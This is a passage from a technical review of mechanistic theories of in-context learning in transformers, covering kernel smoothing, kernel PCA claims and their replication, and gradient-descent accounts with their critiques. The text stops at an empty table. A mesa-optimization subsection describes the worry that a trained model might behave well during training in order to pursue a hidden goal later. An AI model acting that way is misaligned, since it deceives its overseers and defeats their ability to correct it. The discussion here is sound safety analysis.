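where vec lists a matrix's entries as one vector and $e(y_i)$ has a 1 at the label's position and zeros elsewhere. With probability $1-\delta$, the gap between this prediction and ideal Bayesian inference is at most about

$$\eta^2\epsilon_\theta + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{4m}{\delta}}$$

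for $n$ examples and a vocabulary of $m$ tokens. The second term vanishes as examples accumulate. The first doesn't, because $\epsilon_\theta$ measures how far the task's text differs from pretraining text and $\eta$ bounds the size of the matrices $T_x$. So the theorem guarantees convergence only up to a fixed error.

The theorem also concerns ideal inference, not transformers. Han and colleagues describe the link to attention as a loose analogy, in which earlier layers compute something like $T_x$ and a later layer compares examples. They support the analogy by arguing that direct Bayesian inference needs a chain of matrix products that grows with the prompt, which a network of fixed depth can't carry out, whereas a single attention layer can take a weighted vote. Their kernel, however, is a plain dot product that can be negative, while attention weights are always positive.

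To see whether a real model does this, they examined the attention heads of GPT-J on prompts that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Attention from the last token concentrated on the end of the new review, the start of the prompt and the labels of the examples. They then tried to predict the model's answer from one head at a time, taking the head's highest attention weight within each example as that example's vote for its label. If a head's highest weights are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.04 on examples labeled positive, negative and positive, positive wins by 0.09 to 0.08.

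The best head's vote matched the model's answer on 89.2 percent of reviews. Heads whose votes matched more often also tended to attend more to examples for which the model would predict similar next words, although these correlations were not high. The single head that did best across six classification tasks matched the model's answers between 62.2 and 81.7 percent of the time, depending on the task.

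This evidence is weaker than it looks. Picking the best of 448 heads raises the score, and a head that spread its attention evenly would vote for the most common label in the prompt. Han and colleagues did not run the vote on an untrained model or ablate the heads, so the votes may track the answer without causing it. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the 2023 version reports 38.3 percent accuracy for the model, 97.4 percent for the best head, and 62.8 percent agreement between the two. With those accuracies, they could agree on at most 40.9 percent of cases.

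The theory accounts for several facts about prompts. Examples similar to the new input help because they act like a narrower bandwidth, which reduces blurring. Changing the set of labels hurts because the output is a vote among the labels shown. Unusual examples hurt because they increase $\epsilon_\theta$. But researchers already knew these facts, so none of them meets the third test.

Han and colleagues also name two facts that their theory can't explain. Reordering the examples can change a model's answer, though a sum over examples has no order. Models also often answer correctly when the example labels are random, which should make a weighted vote over those labels unreliable. Either fact shows that kernel regression is at most part of what language models do with examples. The theory may fit better for transformers trained only on regression problems. *Understanding In-Context Learning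 on Structured Manifolds* reports that attention scores in such models correlate highly with a Gaussian kernel.

### The claim that attention performs kernel PCA

A more ambitious proposal also covers the value vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, called principal axes, and kernel PCA does the same after mapping the data into a space where a kernel gives the dot products. In *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, Teo and Nguyen (2024) argue that attention projects each query onto the principal axes of the keys.

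Their derivation starts with a feature map $\varphi$ that divides out a scale factor $g$. An axis $u_d$ is a weighted sum of the centered keys in feature space, with weights $a_{jd}$ whose average is $\bar a_d$. Projecting a query onto it gives

$$\varphi(q)^\top u_d = \sum_j \frac{K(q,k_j)}{\sum_i K(q,k_i)}\; \dot v_{jd}, \qquad \dot v_{jd} = \frac{a_{jd} - \bar a_d}{g(k_j)}, \qquad g(k_j) = \sum_i K(k_j,k_i)$$

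With the exponential kernel, the fraction is the softmax attention weight, so the projection is an attention output with values $\dot v_j$. The weights $a_d$ are an eigenvector of the centered Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of keys in feature space.

The algebra is correct, but it requires particular values. Suppose there are only two keys, of equal length. By symmetry, the only axis weights them equally with opposite signs, so their values must be $c$ and $-c$ whatever the tokens are. A transformer computes its values as $W_V x_j$, which could just as well be 3 and 5. Teo and Nguyen deal with this by letting the model learn the values from data, and propose that training brings them close to $\dot v_j$. They left the proof to future work, so the claim about trained models is a fitted correspondence that depends on measurements.

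"Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis" gives two pieces of evidence that self-attention performs kernel PCA. First, PCA minimizes the error between the original points and their projections, and this error fell as a small vision transformer was trained. Second, the paper works backward from the learned values to the eigenvectors they imply. Multiplying a true eigenvector by the Gram matrix scales every entry by the same factor, and the factors for these vectors differed by almost nothing compared with the eigenvalues, which averaged 40.07 and reached 648.46. The paper then uses the framework to design RPC-Attention, an attention layer that is more robust to corrupted data.

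Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, tested the claim directly. They took 10 pretrained vision transformers, computed $\dot v$ from the keys for 100 random images, and compared it with the learned values in every head of every layer. None of 114,000 comparisons matched entry by entry, even with a loose tolerance. They then tried more forgiving measures, on all of which a perfect match scores 1:

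| Measure | Range across the 10 models |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, columns in the given order | 0.09–0.15 |
| Cosine similarity, columns matched as favorably as possible | 0.29–0.32 |
| Linear alignment (CKA) | 0.05–0.11 |
| Kernel alignment (CKA) | 0.25–0.32 |

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a standard way to compare two sets of representations that may be rotated relative to each other. Even scores near 0.3 are weak evidence of a link, because favorable matching would also give unrelated vectors a score above zero. In nine BERT-type language models, the best matched cosine was 0.57 and linear alignment was at most 0.13.

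The replication also undermined both of the original measurements. Sarıtaş and Yıldız could reproduce the falling error with the original code, but the published plot showed the logarithm of the error without being labelled as such, and the code left out a scaling factor. After they corrected this, the squared length of $\varphi(q)$ was about 0.001, while that of the head's output was orders of magnitude larger. The output therefore couldn't be a projection of $\varphi(q)$ onto perpendicular axes of length 1, because such a projection can't be longer than the original vector. The error fell mainly because the outputs shrank during training, not because they approached the projections.

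In the replication, the Gram matrix's average eigenvalues were between 0.000033 and 0.000067, and no model's maximum exceeded 0.00033. The original paper reported values nearly a million times larger and came with no code for computing them. Such values are impossible under the matrix's definition. Each diagonal entry is $K(k_j,k_j)/g(k_j)^2$, and since $g(k_j) \ge K(k_j,k_j) \ge 1$, no diagonal entry can exceed 1. For an image split into 197 tokens, as is usual for these models, the eigenvalues therefore add up to at most 197. If all the kernel values are close to 1, the diagonal entries are about $1/197^2$, or 0.000026, close to the replication's averages.

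Small differences are impressive only when the eigenvalues are large. If the matrix multiplies everything by nearly zero, the scaling factors will all be close to zero for almost any vector. Sarıtaş and Yıldız demonstrated this by adding noise to true eigenvectors. The resulting plot looked much the same, although the differences had grown from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-7}$.

The replication has limitations of its own:

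- It used a stand-in for the projection error, the absolute difference between squared lengths. The exact error requires knowing which axis belongs to which output coordinate, and with 64 coordinates there are far too many assignments to try.
- Computing the eigenvalues was numerically unstable for some models, so the researchers standardized the keys first. Without this step, one model's largest eigenvalue was about five times higher, but still only 0.00115.
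- They compared values in one direction only, from the keys to the predicted values. The reverse direction requires inverting a matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector. That matrix has no inverse, because it turns every constant vector into zero.

The last point is a bigger problem for the original study, which relied on this inverse to obtain its eigenvectors.

Teo and Nguyen last revised their paper in October 2024, seven months before the critique, and do not appear to have published a reply. Sarıtaş and Yıldız leave open whether RPC-Attention is useful, and suggest that it works by supplementing ordinary attention. They also contrast Teo and Nguyen's claim with Primal-Attention, a related method from 2023 that adds a term to the training loss to push a layer toward a similar decomposition, which nothing in training would otherwise require.

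*Attention-based PCA* (Maulen-Soto and Boyer, 2026) proves a narrower connection to PCA: attention layers trained on Gaussian data learn parameters that align with the principal eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. The result concerns ordinary PCA and a single simplified layer, and it doesn't imply that the values in a vision transformer encode a Gram matrix.

### Building the kernel into a model

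Another option is to make a model use a kernel instead of looking for one inside it. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, did this with TabICL, a transformer that classifies rows of a table. TabICL takes in a set of labeled rows and a new row, and predicts the new row's label in one pass without retraining. Normally, an MLP turns the final embedding into a prediction. Their version, KernelICL, replaces this MLP with the Nadaraya-Watson formula:

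$$\hat y(x) = \sum_i w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{K\big(h_D(x), h_D(x_i)\big)}{\sum_j K\big(h_D(x), h_D(x_j)\big)}$$

Here $h_D$ is the embedding, which depends on the whole labeled dataset $D$. A prediction of 0.8 for diabetes means rows labeled diabetic receive 80 percent of the weight, and a user can list those rows.

Distances between embeddings are meaningful only if identical rows get the same embedding, whether or not they are labeled. TabICL doesn't guarantee this, because it processes labeled and new rows differently. Miftachov and colleagues therefore run the labeled rows through the last stage a second time, as if they were new. This increased running time by 9 to 16 percent on their benchmark, and can double the embedding time for very large tables. They fine-tuned the model on synthetic tables with a Gaussian or a dot-product kernel, and also tested a version that gives equal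 weight to the $k$ nearest neighbors.

They evaluated it on 55 datasets with two classes each, ranging from 645 to 109,099 rows:

| Model | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| TabICL, ensemble | 83.33 |
| TabICL, single model | 83.05 |
| TabICL with a new MLP, fine-tuned the same way | 82.91 |
| KernelICL, dot product | 82.88 |
| KernelICL, Gaussian | 82.87 |
| KernelICL, nearest neighbors | 82.79 |

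None of the differences between KernelICL and TabICL was statistically significant. The third row is the fairest comparison, and the kernel lowered scores by at most 0.12 percentage points relative to it.

An explicit average can still have too many terms to read. Miftachov and colleagues measure its length by the perplexity of the weights, $\exp(-\sum_i w_i \log w_i)$, which is roughly the number of rows that matter. In the earlier example with three keys, it is 2.57 for softmax weights at $h = 1$ and 1.38 for sparsemax. At its most accurate settings, the Gaussian version of KernelICL had an average perplexity of 28.6 percent of the dataset, so a prediction from 10,000 rows would effectively use nearly 2,900 of them. Using only the five nearest neighbors makes a prediction easy to check, but it lowered mean accuracy to 81.28 percent. With about equally few rows, KernelICL's nearest-neighbor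 version was still about 5 points more accurate than ordinary nearest neighbors, which measures distance between the raw rows.

In *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning* (2026), a later workshop paper, the model wrongly predicts diabetes for a 67-year-old with a glucose level of 194. The three neighbors behind the prediction all had diabetes and glucose levels between 190 and 197, but two were only 39 and 55 years old. A doctor who saw these neighbors could decide that they are poor comparisons and overrule the model.

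The list doesn't explain why the model treats these patients as similar, because the transformer still computes the embeddings. On the diabetes data, the neighbors were closer in glucose and body mass index than those chosen by ordinary nearest neighbors, but further apart in insulin. This describes the embeddings' output but doesn't explain how they work. The workshop paper therefore replaces "interpretable" in the title with "inspectable" and limits the claim to the prediction layer.

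The weights also don't measure how much each row influenced the prediction. Since $h_D$ depends on every labeled row, deleting a patient changes the embeddings of all the others. A patient with zero weight could therefore still affect the prediction by changing which patients are the nearest neighbors.

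## In-context learning as gradient descent in small transformers

A kernel smoother with positive weights can only average the labels in its examples. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the input 3, it predicts a number between 2 and 4, while a regression line through the origin gives 6. Small transformers can learn to make the regression prediction. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) studied this by drawing a random weight vector $w$, filling the prompt with pairs $(x_i, w^\top x_i)$, and having a transformer predict the label of a new input. Each prompt has its own $w$, so the model can't store the answer during training and has to compute it from the examples.

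One proposal is that the layers of a small transformer perform gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, the same procedure that trained the model.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

The simplest version comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They drop the softmax and put each input and its label into a single token, $(x_i, y_i)$. Suppose a regression starts from weights $w_0$ and takes one step of size $\eta$ on the loss $\frac12\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$. The weights change by

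$$\Delta w = -\eta \sum_i \left(w_0^\top x_i - y_i\right) x_i$$

and the prediction for a new input $x$ changes by

$$\Delta w^\top x = -\eta \sum_i \left(w_0^\top x_i - y_i\right)\left(x_i^\top x\right)$$

The second formula is linear attention. The dot product $x_i^\top x$ compares a key with a query, and the error $w_0^\top x_i - y_i$ is the value. An attention layer computes this formula if $W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep the input part of each token and discard the label, $W_V$ computes the error and writes it into the label slot, and the output matrix multiplies by $\eta$. The layer then adds $-\Delta w^\top x$ to the label slot of the new token, and the model flips the sign when it reads out the answer.

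With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the gradient step gives

$$w = 0 + 0.1\,(2\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 2) = 1$$

so the prediction at 3 is 3. In the attention layer, the query 3 has dot products of 3 and 6 with the two keys, and the values are −2 and −4. The layer adds $0.1\,(-2\cdot 3 - 4\cdot 6) = -3$ to the label slot, which had been 0, and flipping the sign gives the same 3.

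The layer also updates the examples, reducing their labels from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, the errors that remain at a weight of 1. A second identical layer can therefore take the next step without being given the current weight. It raises the prediction to 4.5, a third raises it to 5.25, and further layers bring it closer to 6. Computing the exact answer requires division, since the best weight is 10/5. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) calls gradient descent a natural choice for a transformer because attention multiplies its inputs, and repeated multiplication and addition can approximate division.

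So far this is only a possibility construction, and for a simplified architecture.

### What training finds in one layer

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training reaches these weights by training single linear attention layers on problems with 10 examples and 10 input dimensions. They compared each layer with one gradient step whose size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. On new tasks, the layer and the gradient step had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions. They also measured how each prediction responds to small changes in the new input. For a linear predictor, this sensitivity is the weight vector, and the vectors for the layer and the gradient step pointed in almost the same direction.

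They also compared the weights themselves, which is more direct evidence. The construction fixes the weights only up to a scale factor. Once the researchers corrected for this, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss. When they made the inputs larger than in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way.

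The match weakened as the models became more like ordinary transformers. A softmax layer with one head couldn't get its loss as low as a gradient step does. For small scores, $e^a$ is roughly $1 + a$, so softmax adds an unwanted constant to every weight. A second head with reversed scores can subtract most of it, and two-headed layers learned roughly this cancellation. They came much closer to gradient descent but still had a higher loss. Layer normalization also reduced accuracy and similarity to gradient descent.

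When inputs and labels were separate tokens, as they would be in text, a two-layer model matched only one gradient step. Shortly before the model's loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token. Von Oswald and colleagues took this as evidence that the first layer copies each label next to its input and the second performs the gradient step. They could not train this model without softmax in the first layer, so softmax seems to help with the copying even though it interferes with the regression.

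### How few options a linear layer has

The one-layer result is less surprising than it looks, because a linear layer has very few algorithms to choose from. Its output is a sum of products of the examples' inputs and labels with the new input. Some of these terms contain no labels and others contain two. Since $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, those terms carry no information about the sign of the answer, and they only add error. What remains has the form

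$$\hat y = x^\top A \sum_i y_i x_i$$

for some matrix $A$. If all input directions are alike, the best $A$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the only thing left to learn is the step size.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, prove that this form is optimal for one linear layer on Gaussian data. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and equal variance in every direction, the best step size is $n/(n+d+1)$ when the loss is averaged over the examples. In 10 dimensions, that is 0.48 for 10 examples and 0.99 for 1,000, so the layer learns to take smaller steps when it has fewer examples.

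If some directions vary more than others, $A$ becomes a preconditioner, a matrix that gives each direction its own step size. For a direction with variance $\lambda_i$, the best value is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac1n\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With 20 examples and two directions with variances of 100 and 1, the step sizes are 0.009 and 0.164 respectively. The preconditioner is part of the trained weights, so it reflects the typical prompt and stays the same for every prompt.

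The layer's computation can also be described as taking a scaled average. One of the baselines in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* estimates $w$ by averaging the products $y_i x_i$. In the worked example, that average is 5, and multiplying it by 0.2 gives the same weight of 1. A first gradient step from zero equals this average up to scale, so no experiment on a one-layer model can distinguish the two descriptions. Deeper models are a better test, because only the gradient descent description gives a reason to expect a second layer to correct the errors left by the first.

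### GD++ and its extra parameters

Deeper linear models did better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model that applies the same linear layer twice, and it beat two gradient steps while its sensitivities drifted away from those of gradient descent. They found that a variant they named GD++ fitted much better. Along with each gradient step, it changes the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow \left(I - \gamma \sum_i x_i x_i^\top\right) x_j$$

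Gradient descent is slow when the data vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step small enough to be stable along the widest direction makes little progress along the narrowest. The change to the inputs evens out the directions by turning each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the matrix $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. If the eigenvalues are 5 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, they become 1.25 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 5 to 1.54. A second layer with $\gamma = 1/3$ lowers it to 1.01.

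There is reason to doubt the match with GD++, because the researchers turned to it after plain gradient descent had failed to match, and it has an extra parameter to adjust. With enough adjustable parameters, almost any algorithm could be made to fit.

GD++ needed only two parameters to match the model with a repeated layer, though, and ten to match a model with five separate layers and more than 2,000 weights. $\gamma$ wasn't entirely free either. For prompts of 10 to 100 examples, von Oswald and colleagues read $\gamma$ off the trained weights and found values from 0.179 down to 0.029, close to those that best even out the directions according to their analysis. Ahn and colleagues later proved that, for data with equal variance in every direction, the training loss of a suitably constrained linear transformer has a critical point, or can come arbitrarily close to one, at weights that implement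 GD++. In their experiments, three-layer models converged to weights of the form the theory describes, with a loss near zero. The proof doesn't show that this solution is the best or the only one.

One-layer models show plain gradient descent rather than the better GD++ because they gain nothing from GD++'s extra operation, which changes the inputs. Ahn and colleagues note that the loss doesn't depend on how the last layer changes the inputs, since no later layer uses them, and a one-layer model's only layer is its last.

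GD++ therefore seems to be more than a post hoc fit, but the evidence is weaker than for one layer. With five layers that each had their own weights, the outputs matched GD++ almost perfectly, but the researchers' simple rescaling no longer aligned the trained and constructed weights closely enough to average them without raising the loss.

The worry that the architecture allows few algorithms also applies to deep linear models. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) prove that every layer of a linear transformer maintains a linear model of the data, whatever its weights. If the weight matrices are diagonal and treat all input directions alike, four numbers per layer describe everything the model can do, and GD++ uses two of them. Their experiments suggest that the other two can matter. Models trained on data whose label noise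 varied from prompt to prompt did much better on it than GD++. They had learned to shrink their predictions according to the noise and to use something like momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps. Other algorithms were therefore available, and changing the data was enough for training to find one.

### Least squares and Newton's method

Larger softmax models mostly resemble exact solvers. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained models with up to 16 layers on regression problems in 8 dimensions. They looked especially at prompts with fewer than 8 examples, where many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and different methods choose different ones. The largest models' predictions matched those of ordinary least squares, which picks the shortest of these vectors. When the labels were noisy, the predictions matched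 ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and the best-fitting penalty was the statistically optimal one for each noise level.

Models with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, though not close in absolute terms. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more were closest to least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks to decode intermediate quantities from the models' activations. The sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ became decodable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. Decoding the sum worked significantly worse in a control model for which $w$ never changed, so that it had nothing to learn from the prompt. But gradient descent and ridge regression both use that sum, so finding it isn't evidence for one over the other.

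Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the speed of the candidates instead. A second-order method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Their main example is an iterative form of Newton's method, which improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k \sum_i y_i x_i$$

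For the two pairs in the worked example, $S$ is 5 and the correct weight is 2. Starting both methods at a weight of 1 gives

| Further steps | Gradient descent | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the error at every step, while Newton's method squares the relative error.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer softmax model on 20-dimensional problems. They fitted a new output layer at each depth to read out the model's predictions, then looked for the number of iterations of Newton's method and of gradient descent that best matched them. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the model grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps.

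They then gave half of the directions 100 times the variance of the others. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. Because they had rotated the directions at random for each prompt, no preconditioner stored in the weights could have solved the problem, so the model must be computing some correction from the prompt.

This is good evidence against plain gradient descent, but it doesn't establish that the model uses Newton's method. Another second-order algorithm, BFGS, corresponded to the layers just as steadily, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers. A 12-layer model built that way would run four iterations, far fewer than 21, so the trained model must compute its answers differently.

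The disagreement with the gradient-descent account is also smaller than the titles suggest. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that GD++, with suitable parameters, converges at the rate typical of second-order methods by computing its change to the inputs from the prompt's own data. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this result and treat it as support for their own account. Calling GD++ a kind of gradient descent or a second-order method is partly a matter of naming. For deep models, however, the experiments do rule out the original account, in which each layer performs one plain gradient step.

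### The effect of task diversity

All of these experiments drew new regression problems throughout training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead trained 8-layer transformers on fixed sets of weight vectors, ranging in size from a handful to about a million, and tested them on new vectors.

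A model trained this way could memorize the set. The best strategy for its training data is to average the stored weight vectors, counting those that fit the prompt more heavily. For new tasks, ridge regression is best. Suppose training included only the slopes 1 and 2.5, and the noise variance is 0.25. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the memorizing strategy relies almost entirely on the slope 2.5 and predicts 7.50 for an input of 3, while ridge regression predicts 5.71.

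With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing strategy and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression. Training on more examples of each task made the models more like the memorizing strategy below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. The shift toward ridge regression above the threshold is surprising because the memorizing strategy would still have had a lower training loss there.

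The threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller model, and penalizing large weights lowered it. Von Oswald and colleagues had seen something similar in their linear layers, which failed to match gradient descent when trained on 128 tasks but matched it almost perfectly when trained on more than about 2,000.

Raventós and colleagues compared only predictions, so their results don't show how the models compute ridge regression. They do show that transformers don't always learn the same algorithm in context, since the same architecture can end up with either strategy. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise concludes that the learned rule depends strongly on the training distribution.

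Even transformers trained in the same way may learn different algorithms. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which researchers altered regression prompts to make a transformer predict wrongly. The altered prompts often failed against classical algorithms and against transformers trained from other random seeds. If all of these ran the same algorithm, the prompts should have worked on all of them.

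The 2026 paper extends the gradient-descent account to logistic regression. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may learn to classify by gradient descent with a kernel.

### Mesa-optimization

Safety researchers took an interest in these toy models because of a concern that Evan Hubinger and colleagues had raised in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They warned that training might select a model that is itself an optimizer, which they called a mesa-optimizer. Such a model searches for whatever scores well on an internal objective. That objective could differ from the one used in training, and training might not reveal the difference. In the worst case, a model that understood its situation would behave well during training so that it could pursue a different goal later.

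In 2022 this concern was largely theoretical. Von Oswald and colleagues described their trained transformers as mesa-optimizers, which seemed to give researchers a concrete example to analyze. They also hypothesized that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but this has to be tested separately on pretrained models. Their follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023), extended the work to autoregressive models, which predict each element of a sequence from the earlier ones. According to Fu and colleagues, it argues that transformers are strongly biased toward learning gradient-based optimization.

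Hubinger and colleagues were worried about systems that search through options and score them by an objective they represent internally. A least-squares solver is an optimizer in a much narrower sense. The one-layer model multiplies and adds to produce a result equal to a gradient step, without computing a loss or comparing candidate weights. Deeper models refine a set of regression weights over several layers, but only for one prompt. Nothing in the experiments suggests that these models represent the outside world, choose actions or keep a goal from one prompt to the next.

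The solver also fails differently from a model with a goal of its own, which would still be competent in a new situation and would use that competence for something its developers didn't want. Suppose the layer in the worked example, with its fixed step size of 0.1, receives the pairs (3, 6) and (6, 12). The correct weight is still 2, but the step moves the weight to 9, so the prediction at 3 is 27 instead of 6. The layer overshoots because its step size is too large for these inputs.

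The results on task diversity come somewhat closer to the original concern. Above the threshold, the models learned a procedure that did not minimize their training loss, so the loss alone was not enough to predict their behavior on new tasks. In that case the mismatch was helpful, because it let the models solve problems they had never seen.

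## Does gradient descent explain in-context learning in language models?

The transformers that learned regression in context were trained only on regression problems. Language models also learn from examples in a prompt, even though they train on ordinary text, which rarely looks like a list of labeled examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that language models do this by implicit finetuning. Finetuning means training an already trained model further on examples of a task, which changes its stored weights by gradient descent. On this account, attending to the examples in a prompt has much the same effect as training on them.

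This goes well beyond the claim about regression, because the gradient steps would adjust the language model itself rather than a small linear model that existed only in the activations.

### From a gradient step to attention and back

The rewriting of a gradient step as linear attention works for any linear layer, not only for regression. Suppose a layer with weights $W_0$ trains on the inputs $x'_i$, and let the error signal $e_i$ be the gradient at its output times the negative learning rate. For a new input $x$, the trained layer computes

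$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\left(x_i'^\top x\right), \qquad \Delta W = \sum_i e_i x_i'^\top$$

The old inputs serve as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query.

Dai and colleagues then ran the algebra in reverse. They split a prompt into example tokens, with keys $k'_i$ and values $v'_i$, and question tokens, with keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$. Without the softmax and the scaling, a head outputs

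$$\Big(\underbrace{\sum_j v_j k_j^\top}_{W_{\text{ZSL}}} + \underbrace{\sum_i v'_i k_i'^\top}_{\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}}\Big)\, q$$

They treat $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ as the weights for answering with no examples (zero-shot learning) and $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ as an update to those weights. They call the values $v'_i$ "meta-gradients" by analogy with the error signals.

In the three-token example without softmax, let tokens 1 and 2 be the examples and token 3 the question. Then

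$$W_{\text{ZSL}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{ICL}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and their sum turns the query (2, 0) into (2, −4), as before. The meta-gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 2). These are just the value vectors of two tokens, in a layer that nobody trained and with no labels in sight. One can always invent a loss that has them as gradients, such as $-\sum_i v_i'^\top W k'_i$, but nothing ties that loss to getting the task right. In the forward direction, the error signals had to come from a real training loss. In the reverse direction, any value vector qualifies, so every attention layer performs "meta-gradient descent", including a random one. The reverse step therefore fails the first test.

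The identity is also restricted. With softmax, token 3 on its own has an attention weight of 1 on itself and outputs (1, 2). Adding the two examples cuts that weight to 0.187, so the examples shrink the original output as well as adding to it. Above the first layer, the question's own vectors already contain information from the examples, so $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is no longer what the model would use without them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they use linear attention only for a qualitative analysis, and that the real mechanism may be more complex.

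### Comparing prompts with finetuning

Only the experiments, then, can support the claim about trained models. Dai and colleagues used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification tasks. Each model received up to 32 examples, either in its prompt or as training data. To make the two settings more comparable, they finetuned only the key and value matrices and used each example once, in the same order as in the prompt.

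The paper lists four properties that the two methods share. Three of them (the same examples, the same order and a direct effect only on keys and values) are consequences of this setup. The fourth, that both perform gradient descent, repeats the algebra. The measurements are more informative:

| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of finetuning's newly correct answers that prompting also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
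| Cosine between the two changes to attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0, for random changes |
| Cosine between the two sets of attention scores on the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355, before finetuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0, for random weights |

The first measure has the highest scores but is the least informative. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, finetuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5 to 73.9 percent, while prompting raised it to 92.7 percent. A method that accurate will correctly classify most of the sentences that finetuning got right, whatever its mechanism. The measure also leaves out the sentences that prompting got right and finetuning got wrong, which must make up at least 18.8 percent of the set.

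Random changes are also a weak baseline for the second measure. Prompting and finetuning both make the model better at the task, and random changes generally don't, so two helpful changes could point in a somewhat similar direction even if different algorithms produced them.

Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new layer. Gradient descent is often used with momentum, so they added a decaying sum of earlier value vectors to the output of attention. In models with 350 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 15.14 to 15.02 on the longest inputs and raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. They took the improvement as further support for their account. But the added term doesn't depend on the keys or the query, whereas momentum on $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ would involve both. A simpler reason to expect an improvement, which they also note,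 is that the term makes the model favor recent tokens, which was already known to help.

### The untrained control

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found problems with both the measures and the baselines.

Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before computing how much it changed. To see why this matters, let $z$ be the output with no examples. Let prompting add a random vector $r$ and finetuning an unrelated random vector $r'$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$ and perpendicular to it and to the other. Both new outputs then have length $2\lVert z\rVert$. After scaling, the change from prompting is

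$$\frac{z + r}{2\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{r - z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

and the change from finetuning is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both now contain $-z$, so their cosine is

$$\frac{(r-z)^\top(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{4\lVert z\rVert^2} = \frac14$$

Two unrelated changes thus score 0.25, which is higher than either model's average in the original study. The inflation is 0.15 when the changes are as long as $z$ and approaches 0.5 when they are very long. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average score fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

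They also corrected the attention measure. The original compared raw attention scores, which are similar partly because both methods start from the same model. Comparing the changes in those scores instead lowered the average similarity from 0.435 to 0.267.

Then they ran the same comparison on untrained models. In one version all the weights were random, and in another the embeddings and layer normalization came from the trained model. Neither version can learn in context. The table gives the corrected scores on five of the tasks, with means over the five:

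| Measure and model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
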